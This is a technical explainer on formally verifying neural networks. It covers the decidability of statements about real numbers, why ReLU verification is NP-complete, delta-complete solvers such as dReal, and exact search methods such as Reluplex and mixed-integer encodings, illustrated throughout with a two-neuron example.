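# Formal verification over real numbers, non-linear functions and random processes, and the problem of scale

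## What formal verification proves, and how a neural network differs from a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the proof covers. A proof can cover all of a system's inputs, even when there are infinitely many or too many to test one by one. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification. The classic methods suit programs and circuits, which move between separate, countable states. A neural network calculates with real numbers and non-linear functions, and often acts in surroundings that change at random, so proofs about it need other mathematics.

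The basic question is whether M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P", where M is a model of the system, either the program text or a mathematical description of it, and P is the property. Often the question also includes a model E of the environment and becomes E, M ⊨ P. If M is a device driver, for instance, E might model the operating system around it. Writing E out makes the assumptions explicit, and the proof guarantees nothing about the driver if the operating system doesn't behave as E describes.

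A small example shows all three. Two processes share two locks, and each needs both to do its work. Process A takes lock 1 and then lock 2, process B takes lock 2 and then lock 1, and each releases both when it has finished. The environment is the scheduler, which may run either process at any moment. The property is that the pair never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a state in which neither process can move. Each process can hold no lock, its first lock or both, which gives nine combinations, but three are impossible because two processes cannot hold the same lock. One of the remaining six is a deadlock, in which A holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2 while B holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1. The property is therefore false, and the run "A takes lock 1, B takes lock 2" is a counterexample, an input or run on which the property fails. If B also takes lock 1 first, only five combinations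 are possible, and at least one process can move in each. Checking these five proves the property for runs of any length under any schedule.

A model checker automates this by exploring every reachable state of a finite model and reporting either that the property holds or a run that breaks it. This becomes harder as the number of states grows. Ten processes with three positions each already have 59,049 combinations, and each additional process triples that number. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) notes that compact symbolic representations help, but that if a system is too large or infinite, the user has to supply a simplified model, and the proof then holds only for that model.

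An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver instead takes a logical formula, which may contain arithmetic, and decides whether any values of the variables make it true. To prove a property, one writes a formula that combines a description of the system with the negation of the property. Any solution is a counterexample; if there is no solution, the property holds. Suppose a program returns x + 1 when the integer x is zero or more, and −x otherwise, and the property is that the result is positive. The formula is "x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ 0, or x < 0 and −x ≤ 0". No integer satisfies it, so the property holds for mathematical integers. But on a machine whose integers wrap round to negative values after 2³¹ − 1, x = 2³¹ − 1 is a counterexample, and the solver can't find it if the formula treats x as a mathematical integer.

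A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, but achieving both is harder. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, shows that no tool can automatically decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Urban and Miné write that a tool's designers can respond by giving up full automation, generality or completeness. A tool that gives up completeness may fail to finish, or may raise a false alarm about a correct program. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement of every formal method, though always relative to stated assumptions, such as the use of mathematical integers in the example above.

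### When M is a neural network

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a layer's weights form a matrix W and its biases form a vector b, the layer turns its input x into ReLU(Wx + b). The whole network is a function that maps n real numbers to m real numbers.

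A feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, is in some respects simpler than a program. It has no loops or pointers, it finishes after the same number of steps on every input, and the verifier can read every weight. But a training procedure adjusted those weights until the outputs fitted a set of examples, so the network lacks structure that a person put there on purpose, such as functions with stated contracts that a proof can use. Wing describes a deep network, crudely by her own account, as a mass of if-then-else statements that nobody would ever write. This description is close to exact for ReLU, because each neuron amounts to "if z is positive, return z, else return 0".

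The other difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A real-valued input has infinitely many possible values, and even if the inputs are limited to the finite set of images that a camera can record, there are too many to check one by one. With 1,000 by 600 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits.

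Two neurons are enough to pose the problem. Let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ and x₂ anywhere between −1 and 1. The two ReLU terms are the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*; adding them up gives a single output. The property to prove is

y ≤ 2.5 for all inputs in the square.

At (1, 1) the network gives 2 + 0 = 2, at (1, 0) it gives 1 + 1 = 2, and at (−1, 0) it gives 0. The largest value anywhere on the square is 2, so the property is true; the proof comes later. A million random tests would all give 2 or less but would leave infinitely many points untried. An SMT solver would check the negated property, that some point in the square makes y greater than 2.5. The bound is deliberately looser than the true maximum, so a method can still prove the property if it overestimates the maximum by no more than 0.5.

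Much of the research on networks concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer at x and at every input x′ within a given distance ε of x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε). For a classifier with one output score per class, the answer is the class with the highest score. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also require that answer to be correct. A counterexample is an adversarial example, such as a picture of a red traffic light that the network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed.

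Suppose a system uses the two-neuron network to answer "high" when y is at least 1 and "low" otherwise. At the input (1, 0), y = 2, so the answer is "high". If each coordinate can move by at most 0.25, both sums inside the ReLUs stay positive, so y equals 2x₁, which is at least 1.5, and the answer remains "high". If each coordinate can move by up to 0.6, the input can reach (0.4, 0), where y is 0.8 and the answer changes to "low". The largest distance at which robustness still holds, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius, is 0.5 for this input, but this doesn't guarantee robustness around any other input.

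### Where probability enters

Wing argues that probability is central to the difference between programs and machine-learned models, because the models are inherently probabilistic. The properties people want these models to have often concern continuous quantities or probabilities, so verification needs techniques that work over real numbers, non-linear functions, probability distributions and stochastic processes (processes that unfold at random over time). She suggests starting from probabilistic logics and from hybrid logics, which reason about discrete and continuous change together.

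The labels on the edges of a deep network are weights, which can be any real number. Wing mistakenly calls them probabilities when illustrating how the model operates over probabilities. In the two-neuron network, the weight from x₂ to the second neuron is −1, which cannot be a probability. A trained feed-forward network is also usually deterministic, giving the same output for the same input. (There are exceptions, such as Bayesian neural networks that draw new weights from a distribution each time they run.) A classifier's last layer often rescales its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people read these as probabilities, but they too are fixed once the input is fixed.

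Wing (2021), in the journal version of *Trustworthy AI*, kept the sentence about edges. Wing (2024), in keynote slides also titled *Trustworthy AI*, left it out, wrote the model as a function from real vectors to a finite list of classes, and named the need as probabilistic reasoning "and Reasoning over Reals", though the slides still describe the model as operating internally over probabilities. The slip matters for the choice of method. If the weights were probabilities, every proof about a network would call for probabilistic reasoning. As things are, both y ≤ 2.5 and local robustness are questions of plain real arithmetic. Wing's list of needed techniques survives the correction, because probability does come in, at other places:

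- Inputs. An engineer may model the images that reach a classifier as random draws from some distribution. The outputs are then random too, but only because the inputs are.
- The environment. A network that steers a car meets gusts of wind, noisy sensors and other drivers, and each of its actions affects what it meets next. One can allow the other drivers to do anything at all, but then an accident is almost always possible and the verifier reports failures that would never occur in practice. Probabilities are a way to be less pessimistic.
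- Training. The procedure typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order; Urban and Miné call this phase "highly non-deterministic". Two runs on the same data can give two different networks, and a proof about one does not carry over to the other.
- Sampling of outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a separate step then draws one at random. The computation of the probabilities is deterministic; the draw is not.
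- The property itself. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people in a data set, limits how far one person's record may shift the probabilities of the results. Fairness definitions often compare averages over a population. An engineer may also ask only that failures be rarer than some stated rate.

### Data in the question, and numbers in the answer

Wing thinks a second difference, the role of data, may matter more than probability. She proposes writing the question as D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the assumptions about the data, especially the data the model will receive after training. D might be a distribution or a stochastic process that generates the inputs.

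For local robustness, D is more or less the same as E, since a model of the environment can also contain probabilities. The data are the neighbourhood of one input, and the property must hold for every point in it, as it would for every input to a program. D adds something when the property concerns a population. Wing observes that nobody expects a recruiting tool to be fair on every conceivable distribution of applicants, but fairness on the training distribution alone is too little. The natural requirement is fairness on that distribution and on all similar ones, which requires a mathematical definition of "similar".

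In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) set out five challenges for proving AI systems correct. The first version of the paper predates Wing's by more than three years. The challenge closest to Wing's list concerns computational engines. They credit engines such as SMT solvers and model checkers for advances in verifying circuits and software. Verifying a self-driving car requires engines for models that combine discrete switching with continuous motion, and that may treat the people nearby as random processes. The car's requirements also include quantities such as performance, but most verifiers at the time answered yes or no. They therefore call for quantitative verification, in which the verifier returns a number.

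For the two-neuron network, the property y ≤ 1.5 is false, with (1, 0) as a counterexample, and a yes-or-no verifier can report nothing more. The probability that the property holds gives more information, but it depends heavily on D. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the property holds with probability 55/64, or about 86%. If in use x₁ always lies between 0.8 and 1, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, then y = 2x₁ is never below 1.6, and the same network satisfies the property with probability zero.

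A probabilistic guarantee therefore depends on how accurately D describes the data. Wing notes that the reasoning may be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests either checking D separately with statistical methods or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it step by step. The guarantee still depends on D either way, and traditional verification has the same weakness with respect to E.

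Whatever D is, Seshia and colleagues expect verification of AI systems to be undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Even for linear hybrid systems, a simple kind of model with both discrete and continuous parts, no algorithm can always determine whether the system can reach a given state. They recommend either looking for narrower classes of problem that are still realistic, or settling for methods that are incomplete or unsound. The second option stretches the word "verification", which they use broadly enough to include simulations that search for failures, even though finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none. The question of whether y can exceed 2.5 belongs to one of the narrower classes. A computer can always settle it for any number of neurons, though the time needed may grow exponentially with that number.

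## Which statements about real numbers a computer can decide

Whether a computer can decide every statement of a given kind about real numbers depends on the operations the statements contain. Statements with only addition and comparisons are decidable. They remain decidable with multiplication, but deciding them takes much more computation. Nobody knows whether they remain decidable when the exponential function is added, and no algorithm can decide all of them if the sine is added. A neural network's activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies, determines which of these operations a formula about the network needs.

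Solvers work on the constraints themselves and sort the infinitely many real values into finitely many cases. They can't go through the real numbers one by one, as a model checker does with states, because no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. Searching only the fractions would miss the solutions of x² = 2, which are not fractions, and would never establish that x² = −1 has no real solution.

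### Sums and products

Linear real arithmetic allows variables, addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and comparisons such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. If a formula is a list of inequalities that must all hold, deciding it is a linear programming problem. Computers can solve these in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The inequalities define a region with flat sides, and if the region is bounded, a linear quantity reaches its largest value at one of finitely many corners. A formula that contains "or" splits into several lists of inequalities, and the number of lists can grow exponentially.

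Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, states properties of networks in linear real arithmetic, which can express many useful ones. He decides its formulas by writing each real number as an infinite string of digits and building an automaton that accepts exactly the strings whose numbers satisfy the formula. The method also handles formulas with "for all" and "there exists".

If a formula can include products of variables, it can contain any polynomial. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement made of polynomials, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers, as Berarducci and Gallinaro recount in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). The algorithm removes the quantifiers and their variables one at a time until only comparisons between numbers remain. For instance, it can replace "There is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with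 the equivalent condition b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x.

The standard practical method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in 1975. It cuts space into cells on which each polynomial keeps the same sign, and tests one point per cell. For example, the polynomial x² + y² − 1 is zero on a circle. The method first finds the values of x where the number of times a vertical line meets the circle changes. These are −1 and 1, and they split the x-axis into two points and three intervals. The region to the left of x = −1 is one cell. The line x = −1 touches the circle once, which gives three cells (the point of contact and a half-line on either side). Between −1 and 1, vertical lines cross the circle twice, which gives five cells. The right side mirrors the left, so the total is 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13, and 13 sample points are enough to settle any question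 about the sign of this polynomial.

Eliminating a variable means comparing the polynomials in pairs, which can roughly square their number. Repeated squaring makes the amount of computation doubly exponential in the number of variables n, so it can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For ten variables, this number has 309 digits. Tarski's theorem is therefore of little practical help for a network with thousands of inputs.

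### The exponential function and the sine

Tarski also asked whether his result still holds if formulas may contain eˣ. The question is open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory, holds for the real numbers. The conjecture concerns lists of n real numbers in which none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. If the n exponentials are added to such a list, then according to the conjecture at least n of the resulting 2n numbers are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except the trivial 0 = 0. For the numbers 1 and e, the list becomes 1, e, e and eᵉ, so e and eᵉ would have to be algebraically independent, which nobody has proved.

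The conjecture matters when a computer has to decide whether two expressions are exactly equal. A computer can detect a difference by calculating enough digits, but if the expressions are equal, it could calculate for ever unless it has some other way to recognise the equality. The conjecture rules out equalities that don't follow from familiar laws such as eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ.

*On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) points out that Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops. Any answer it gives is correct even if the conjecture is false. A new proof by Berarducci and Gallinaro shows why. They give a list of axioms for the real numbers with the exponential function and show that, if the conjecture is true, the axioms prove or refute every statement. To decide a statement, a computer can generate all possible proofs from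 the axioms until it reaches a proof of the statement or of its negation. Because the axioms are true, so is whatever they prove, but without the conjecture the search might never end.

No algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that includes the sine function. The conditions 3 < p < 4 and sin p = 0 have exactly one solution, p = π. Adding sin(p·x) = 0 forces x to be an integer. A formula can therefore express that a polynomial equation has a solution in integers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. The construction needs no "for all", so it applies even to the formulas that SMT solvers accept. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) starts from this undecidability.

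The exponential function can't pick out the integers in this way. Any condition on a single number that uses only polynomials and exponentials holds on finitely many intervals and isolated points, whereas the sine has infinitely many isolated zeros. But on a bounded interval the sine has only finitely many zeros, and Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem extends to this case. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) cites Macintyre and Wilkie for the result that the real numbers with the exponential function, and with sine and cosine on bounded intervals, are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

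### Why ReLU networks are NP-complete to verify

A ReLU neuron can be described using only linear arithmetic and one "or": f = ReLU(z) means "z ≥ 0 and f = z, or z < 0 and f = 0". Whether a ReLU network has a given property is therefore decidable if the property is also linear, and the difficulty comes from the number of "or"s.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For networks, a "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists.

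In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that ReLU verification is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange found and repaired mistakes in both halves of the proof, first in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and then more fully in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

One half has to show that a short proof exists. The counterexample itself may be too long, because a real number can have infinitely many digits, and the 2017 argument gave no limit on the length. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is active (its input is zero or more) or inactive. Once this pattern is fixed, every neuron is a linear function, no "or"s remain, and one linear program can check whether a counterexample fits the pattern.

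The property y ≤ 1.5 is false for the two-neuron network. If we guess that both neurons are active, the linear program is to find x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and 2x₁ > 1.5. The point (1, 0) is a solution, so the pattern "active, active" serves as the short proof that the property is false. A standard theorem about linear programs supplies the missing limit, because it guarantees a solution made of fractions that are not too long. A network with k ReLU neurons has 2ᵏ patterns. If k stays below some fixed number, trying them all takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

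To prove a property, a verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every pattern. There are four patterns for y ≤ 2.5, but 30 neurons give more than a billion. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding local robustness and several related properties of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof.

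The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Edoardo Manino used the translation to create SAT ReLU, a set of test problems for VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between network verifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU neurons, and two outputs.

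Sälzer and Lange use this formula as their example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false, and 1 − x for "not x". A network of the SAT ReLU shape can then have the first output

s = ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

Each term is a penalty for one clause, equal to 1 minus the number of true entries in the clause, or 0 if that is negative. If every input is 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 when no entry is true and 0 otherwise. But the inputs can be any real numbers, and setting all four to ½ also gives s = 0. Setting every input to ½ gives s = 0 for any 3-SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one, because the three entries in each clause then add up to 3/2, which is more than 1.

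The second output excludes such values. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) forces each input to be 0 or 1 with the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. The left side equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above it, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output, b, sums this expression over all the inputs, using two neurons for each. The whole network has 3 + 8 = 11 hidden neurons, and the property to verify is that s and b are never both zero. Here (0, 1, 1, 0) is a counterexample, which makes X₁ and X₂ true and the others false. In general, a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

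The 2017 proof went wrong at this step. For a small ε, it used the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), which was supposed to lie between 0 and ε only if x is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are zero, so x passes the test even though it is halfway between false and true.

The SAT ReLU set contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. It is meant to find bugs in the verifiers, since the right verdict on each network is known in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the right verdict is not known for most problems in the competition.

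Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-complete for deeper networks whose weights and biases all come from just three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

### Sigmoid networks

The sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, contain the exponential function. So do newer activation functions such as Mish and SwiGLU, which *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) shows how to define from eˣ and ordinary arithmetic.

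In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect such networks to Tarski's open question. They consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1) as activation functions. They prove that an algorithm can verify all these networks if and only if an algorithm can decide all statements about the real numbers with the exponential function.

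One direction follows by rewriting formulas. The equation y = σ(x) becomes (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, which uses only products and exponentials. The functions tanh and NLReLU have similar replacements.

The other direction has to recover products and exponentials from the activation functions, although a network itself only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

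because the terms in ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. A formula can express the inverse functions by naming an unknown a with σ(a) = x, and likewise for tanh. Once it has the logarithm, it also has products, since ln a + ln b = ln(ab) for positive numbers.

This second direction depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues list removing it as future work. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they therefore prove that verification is decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer, but not the converse. Verification of such networks might be decidable even if the full theory is not. The theorem also does not show that verifying any of these networks is undecidable. For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, they cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable.

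According to a theorem by Wurm, reported in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), exact verification of networks with certain other activation functions is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. These functions include the arctangent, the Gaussian function and ELU, which equals eˣ − 1 for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Unless the polynomial problem turns out to be in NP, networks with these functions are harder to verify exactly than ReLU networks.

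### Allowing an error of size δ

Gao and colleagues avoid the undecidability by asking a slightly different question. The user chooses a small tolerance δ > 0 and a bounded interval for each variable. The solver rewrites every condition as an equation f(x) = 0, so that g(x) ≥ 0, for instance, becomes g(x) − v = 0 with a new variable v that can't be negative. The weakened formula has |f(x)| ≤ δ in place of each equation. The solver then gives one of two answers:

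- "unsat": the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat": the weakened formula has a solution.

Sometimes both are true, and then either answer counts as correct. A procedure is δ-complete if it always stops with a correct answer in this sense.

Such procedures exist for polynomials, exponentials, sines and any other function that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. To prove this for a single equation f = 0 on a bounded box, one first finds a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point, then calculates f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If any result is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is smaller than 5δ/8, so the weakened equation has a solution. Otherwise, the true value is at least 3δ/8 in size at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 throughout the box, so the original equation has no solution.

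This argument fails without bounds, since the grid would need infinitely many points. A function like eˣ also gets steeper without limit, so no single spacing would be fine enough. With fixed bounds and functions such as the exponential and the sine, the weakened problem is NP-complete, as is the exact problem for ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result that computing a network's output range to within a given tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

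For ten variables with a thousand values each, the grid would have 10³⁰ points, so solvers don't build it in practice. They can instead use interval constraint propagation, which starts from a box containing all the allowed values and shrinks it. Gao and colleagues illustrate one such step with x = y², where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. Suppose the formula also requires x + y = 3.5.

1. From x = y², y must lie between 1 and √2. The solver rounds outwards, so that it can't lose a solution, and keeps [1, 1.415].
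2. From x = 3.5 − y, x must lie in [2.085, 2.5].
3. This has no overlap with [1, 2], so the box is empty and the answer is "unsat".

Two short calculations have ruled out infinitely many pairs of numbers. If the second equation is x + y = 3 instead, the first step is the same, but the second step gives [1.585, 2] for x. Going back to x = y² raises the lower limit of y to 1.258, which lowers the upper limit of x to 1.742. The box keeps shrinking around the solution, near x = 1.697 and y = 1.303. When it is narrower than a preset width, the solver stops and answers "δ-sat". If a box stops shrinking before then, the solver cuts it in two and works on each part. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a small enough width, this procedure is δ-complete if and only if the shrinking step never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and never keeps a box that interval arithmetic already shows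 to contain no solution.

dReal is a solver built on this theory. For formulas with "or", a δ-complete solver can let a SAT solver, a program for purely logical formulas, choose which conditions should hold, and then use interval constraint propagation to check whether they can hold together. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal and notes that it produces a logical proof to certify its answers, which another program can check. The formulas it covers there ask only whether a solution exists. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extend the method to questions such as whether some setting of a controller works for all states.

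An "unsat" answer proves that the original formula has no solution, but "δ-sat" leaves open whether it has one. For example, the two-neuron network has the property y ≤ 2.5. With δ = 0.1, the weakened condition for a counterexample is y > 2.4. No point satisfies this, so the solver must answer "unsat", which proves the property. With δ = 0.6, the condition is y > 1.9, which some points satisfy, so both answers are correct. The property y ≤ 2 is also true, but its weakened condition has a solution for every δ, so the solver never has to answer "unsat".

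Gao and colleagues argue that this matters little for safety, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. This is convincing if δ corresponds to a disturbance that can occur. But if the formula has a separate equation for each neuron, every neuron may be off by δ, and the reported solution may not match anything the network computes. Running the network on the reported input shows whether it is a genuine counterexample. If it isn't, the user can try again with a smaller δ, but this works only if the property holds with a margin.

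### What worst-case hardness implies in practice

NP-completeness concerns the hardest problems of each size. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no verifier can be both exact and fast on all ReLU networks. A verifier can still be fast on many of them, and Manino and colleagues note that the best verifiers for robustness scale to networks with more than a million neurons.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty because many of them may be unable to switch within the inputs examined. Neurons that can switch are called unstable. In the two-neuron network, neither neuron can switch if each input stays within 0.25 of its value at the point (1, 0), so a single linear program replaces checking the four patterns. A small neighbourhood in a large network can have few unstable neurons, whereas in SAT ReLU the inputs range over a whole cube and each input feeds a neuron that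 switches at ½.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that verification can remain hard after a little random noise is added to a network's weights, so hardness does not require weights as carefully chosen as those of SAT ReLU. The construction starts from 3-SAT formulas in which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is already NP-hard, and the large gap between them carries over to the network's output. Even after the random perturbation, polynomial-time verification is therefore impossible unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) summarises.

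The noisy networks in this proof are still constructed from logical formulas, so the result doesn't show that trained networks are typically hard to verify. None of these theorems establishes whether they are, and the main evidence is how long verifiers take on trained networks.

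## Exact search over the cases of a ReLU network

An activation pattern sets each neuron in a ReLU network to active or inactive. As in the proof of NP-completeness, fixing the pattern makes the network a linear function. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a region with flat sides, and a linear program can find the largest output in that region. A verifier can therefore check the network by searching over patterns.

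The two-neuron network has four patterns, and each covers one triangle of the square of inputs:

| Neuron 1, x₁ + x₂ | Neuron 2, x₁ − x₂ | Corners of the region | y | Maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

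The linear program for "active, inactive", for instance, is to maximise x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The triangles overlap only along their edges, where the formulas agree. No input in the square makes y greater than 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

A general SMT solver can run this search, but with n neurons it may have to check all 2ⁿ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that this growth occurs in practice as well as in theory, and looked for a way to avoid most of the cases.

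### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives each neuron two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and at first lets them disagree. For the two-neuron network, it starts from three equations:

b₁ = x₁ + x₂, b₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = f₁ + f₂.

These equations form the tableau. The variables on the left are "basic" and those on the right are "non-basic". The algorithm may change any non-basic variable, and it then recalculates the basic ones so that the equations always hold. To change a basic variable, the algorithm first rearranges an equation to swap that variable with a non-basic one. This step is called a pivot. For example, a pivot can turn y = f₁ + f₂ into f₁ = y − f₂.

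Suppose the property is y < 1.5, so that a counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5. All variables start at zero. At each step, the algorithm first corrects any variable that is outside its bounds, and only then any neuron whose f differs from ReLU(b). One possible run is:

| Change | (x₁, x₂) | (b₁, f₁) | (b₂, f₂) | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
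| Raise y to 1.5 by raising f₁ | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) | 1.5 | neuron 1 |
| Raise b₁ to 1.5 by raising x₁ | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | x₁ is above 1; neuron 2 |
| Lower x₁ to 1 by raising x₂ | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | neuron 2 |
| Raise f₂ to 0.5, which lowers f₁ | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | neuron 1 |
| Raise f₁ to 1.5, which raises y | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | nothing |

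The point (1, 0.5) is a genuine counterexample, and the algorithm found it without splitting the problem into an active and an inactive case.

A repair can also undo an earlier one. In the last step, lowering b₁ to 1 would have corrected neuron 1 but made neuron 2 wrong again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron. When a neuron's count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the search into one branch where b ≥ 0 for that neuron and another where b ≤ 0. A branch has no solution if some basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to bring it closer to its bounds. If no branch has a solution, the property holds.

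Bounds can show whether a neuron is active without a split. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need f₁ + f₂ > 2.5. Neither sum can exceed 2 on the square, so f₁ and f₂ are each at most 2, and each must therefore be greater than 0.5. Both neurons are then active, because their outputs are positive, so y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradiction proves the property with only one pattern checked instead of four. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

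### The same cases as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programs existed long before neural network verification, and a ReLU neuron fits into one with a single extra variable. Suppose the neuron's input z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Let a be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Then f = ReLU(z) is equivalent to four inequalities:

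- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ z
- f ≤ u·a
- f ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes f ≤ z, which together with f ≥ z gives f = z. With a = 0, the third becomes f ≤ 0, so f = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron can't switch and needs no extra variable. Tighter bounds can therefore reduce the number of cases.

Tighter bounds also let the solver discard cases sooner. The solver first allows each a to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least the true maximum. In the two-neuron network, both sums lie between −2 and 2, and with these bounds the first linear program gives y ≤ 3. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the solver must therefore try a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1 separately. The case a₁ = 0 gives y ≤ 2, which is below 2.5, so the solver can drop it. The bounds l = −1,000 and u = 1,000 are also correct, but with them the first linear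 program gives only y ≤ 1,001, and the case a₁ = 0 gives only y ≤ 501. The solver then has to fix a₂ as well and check all four patterns.

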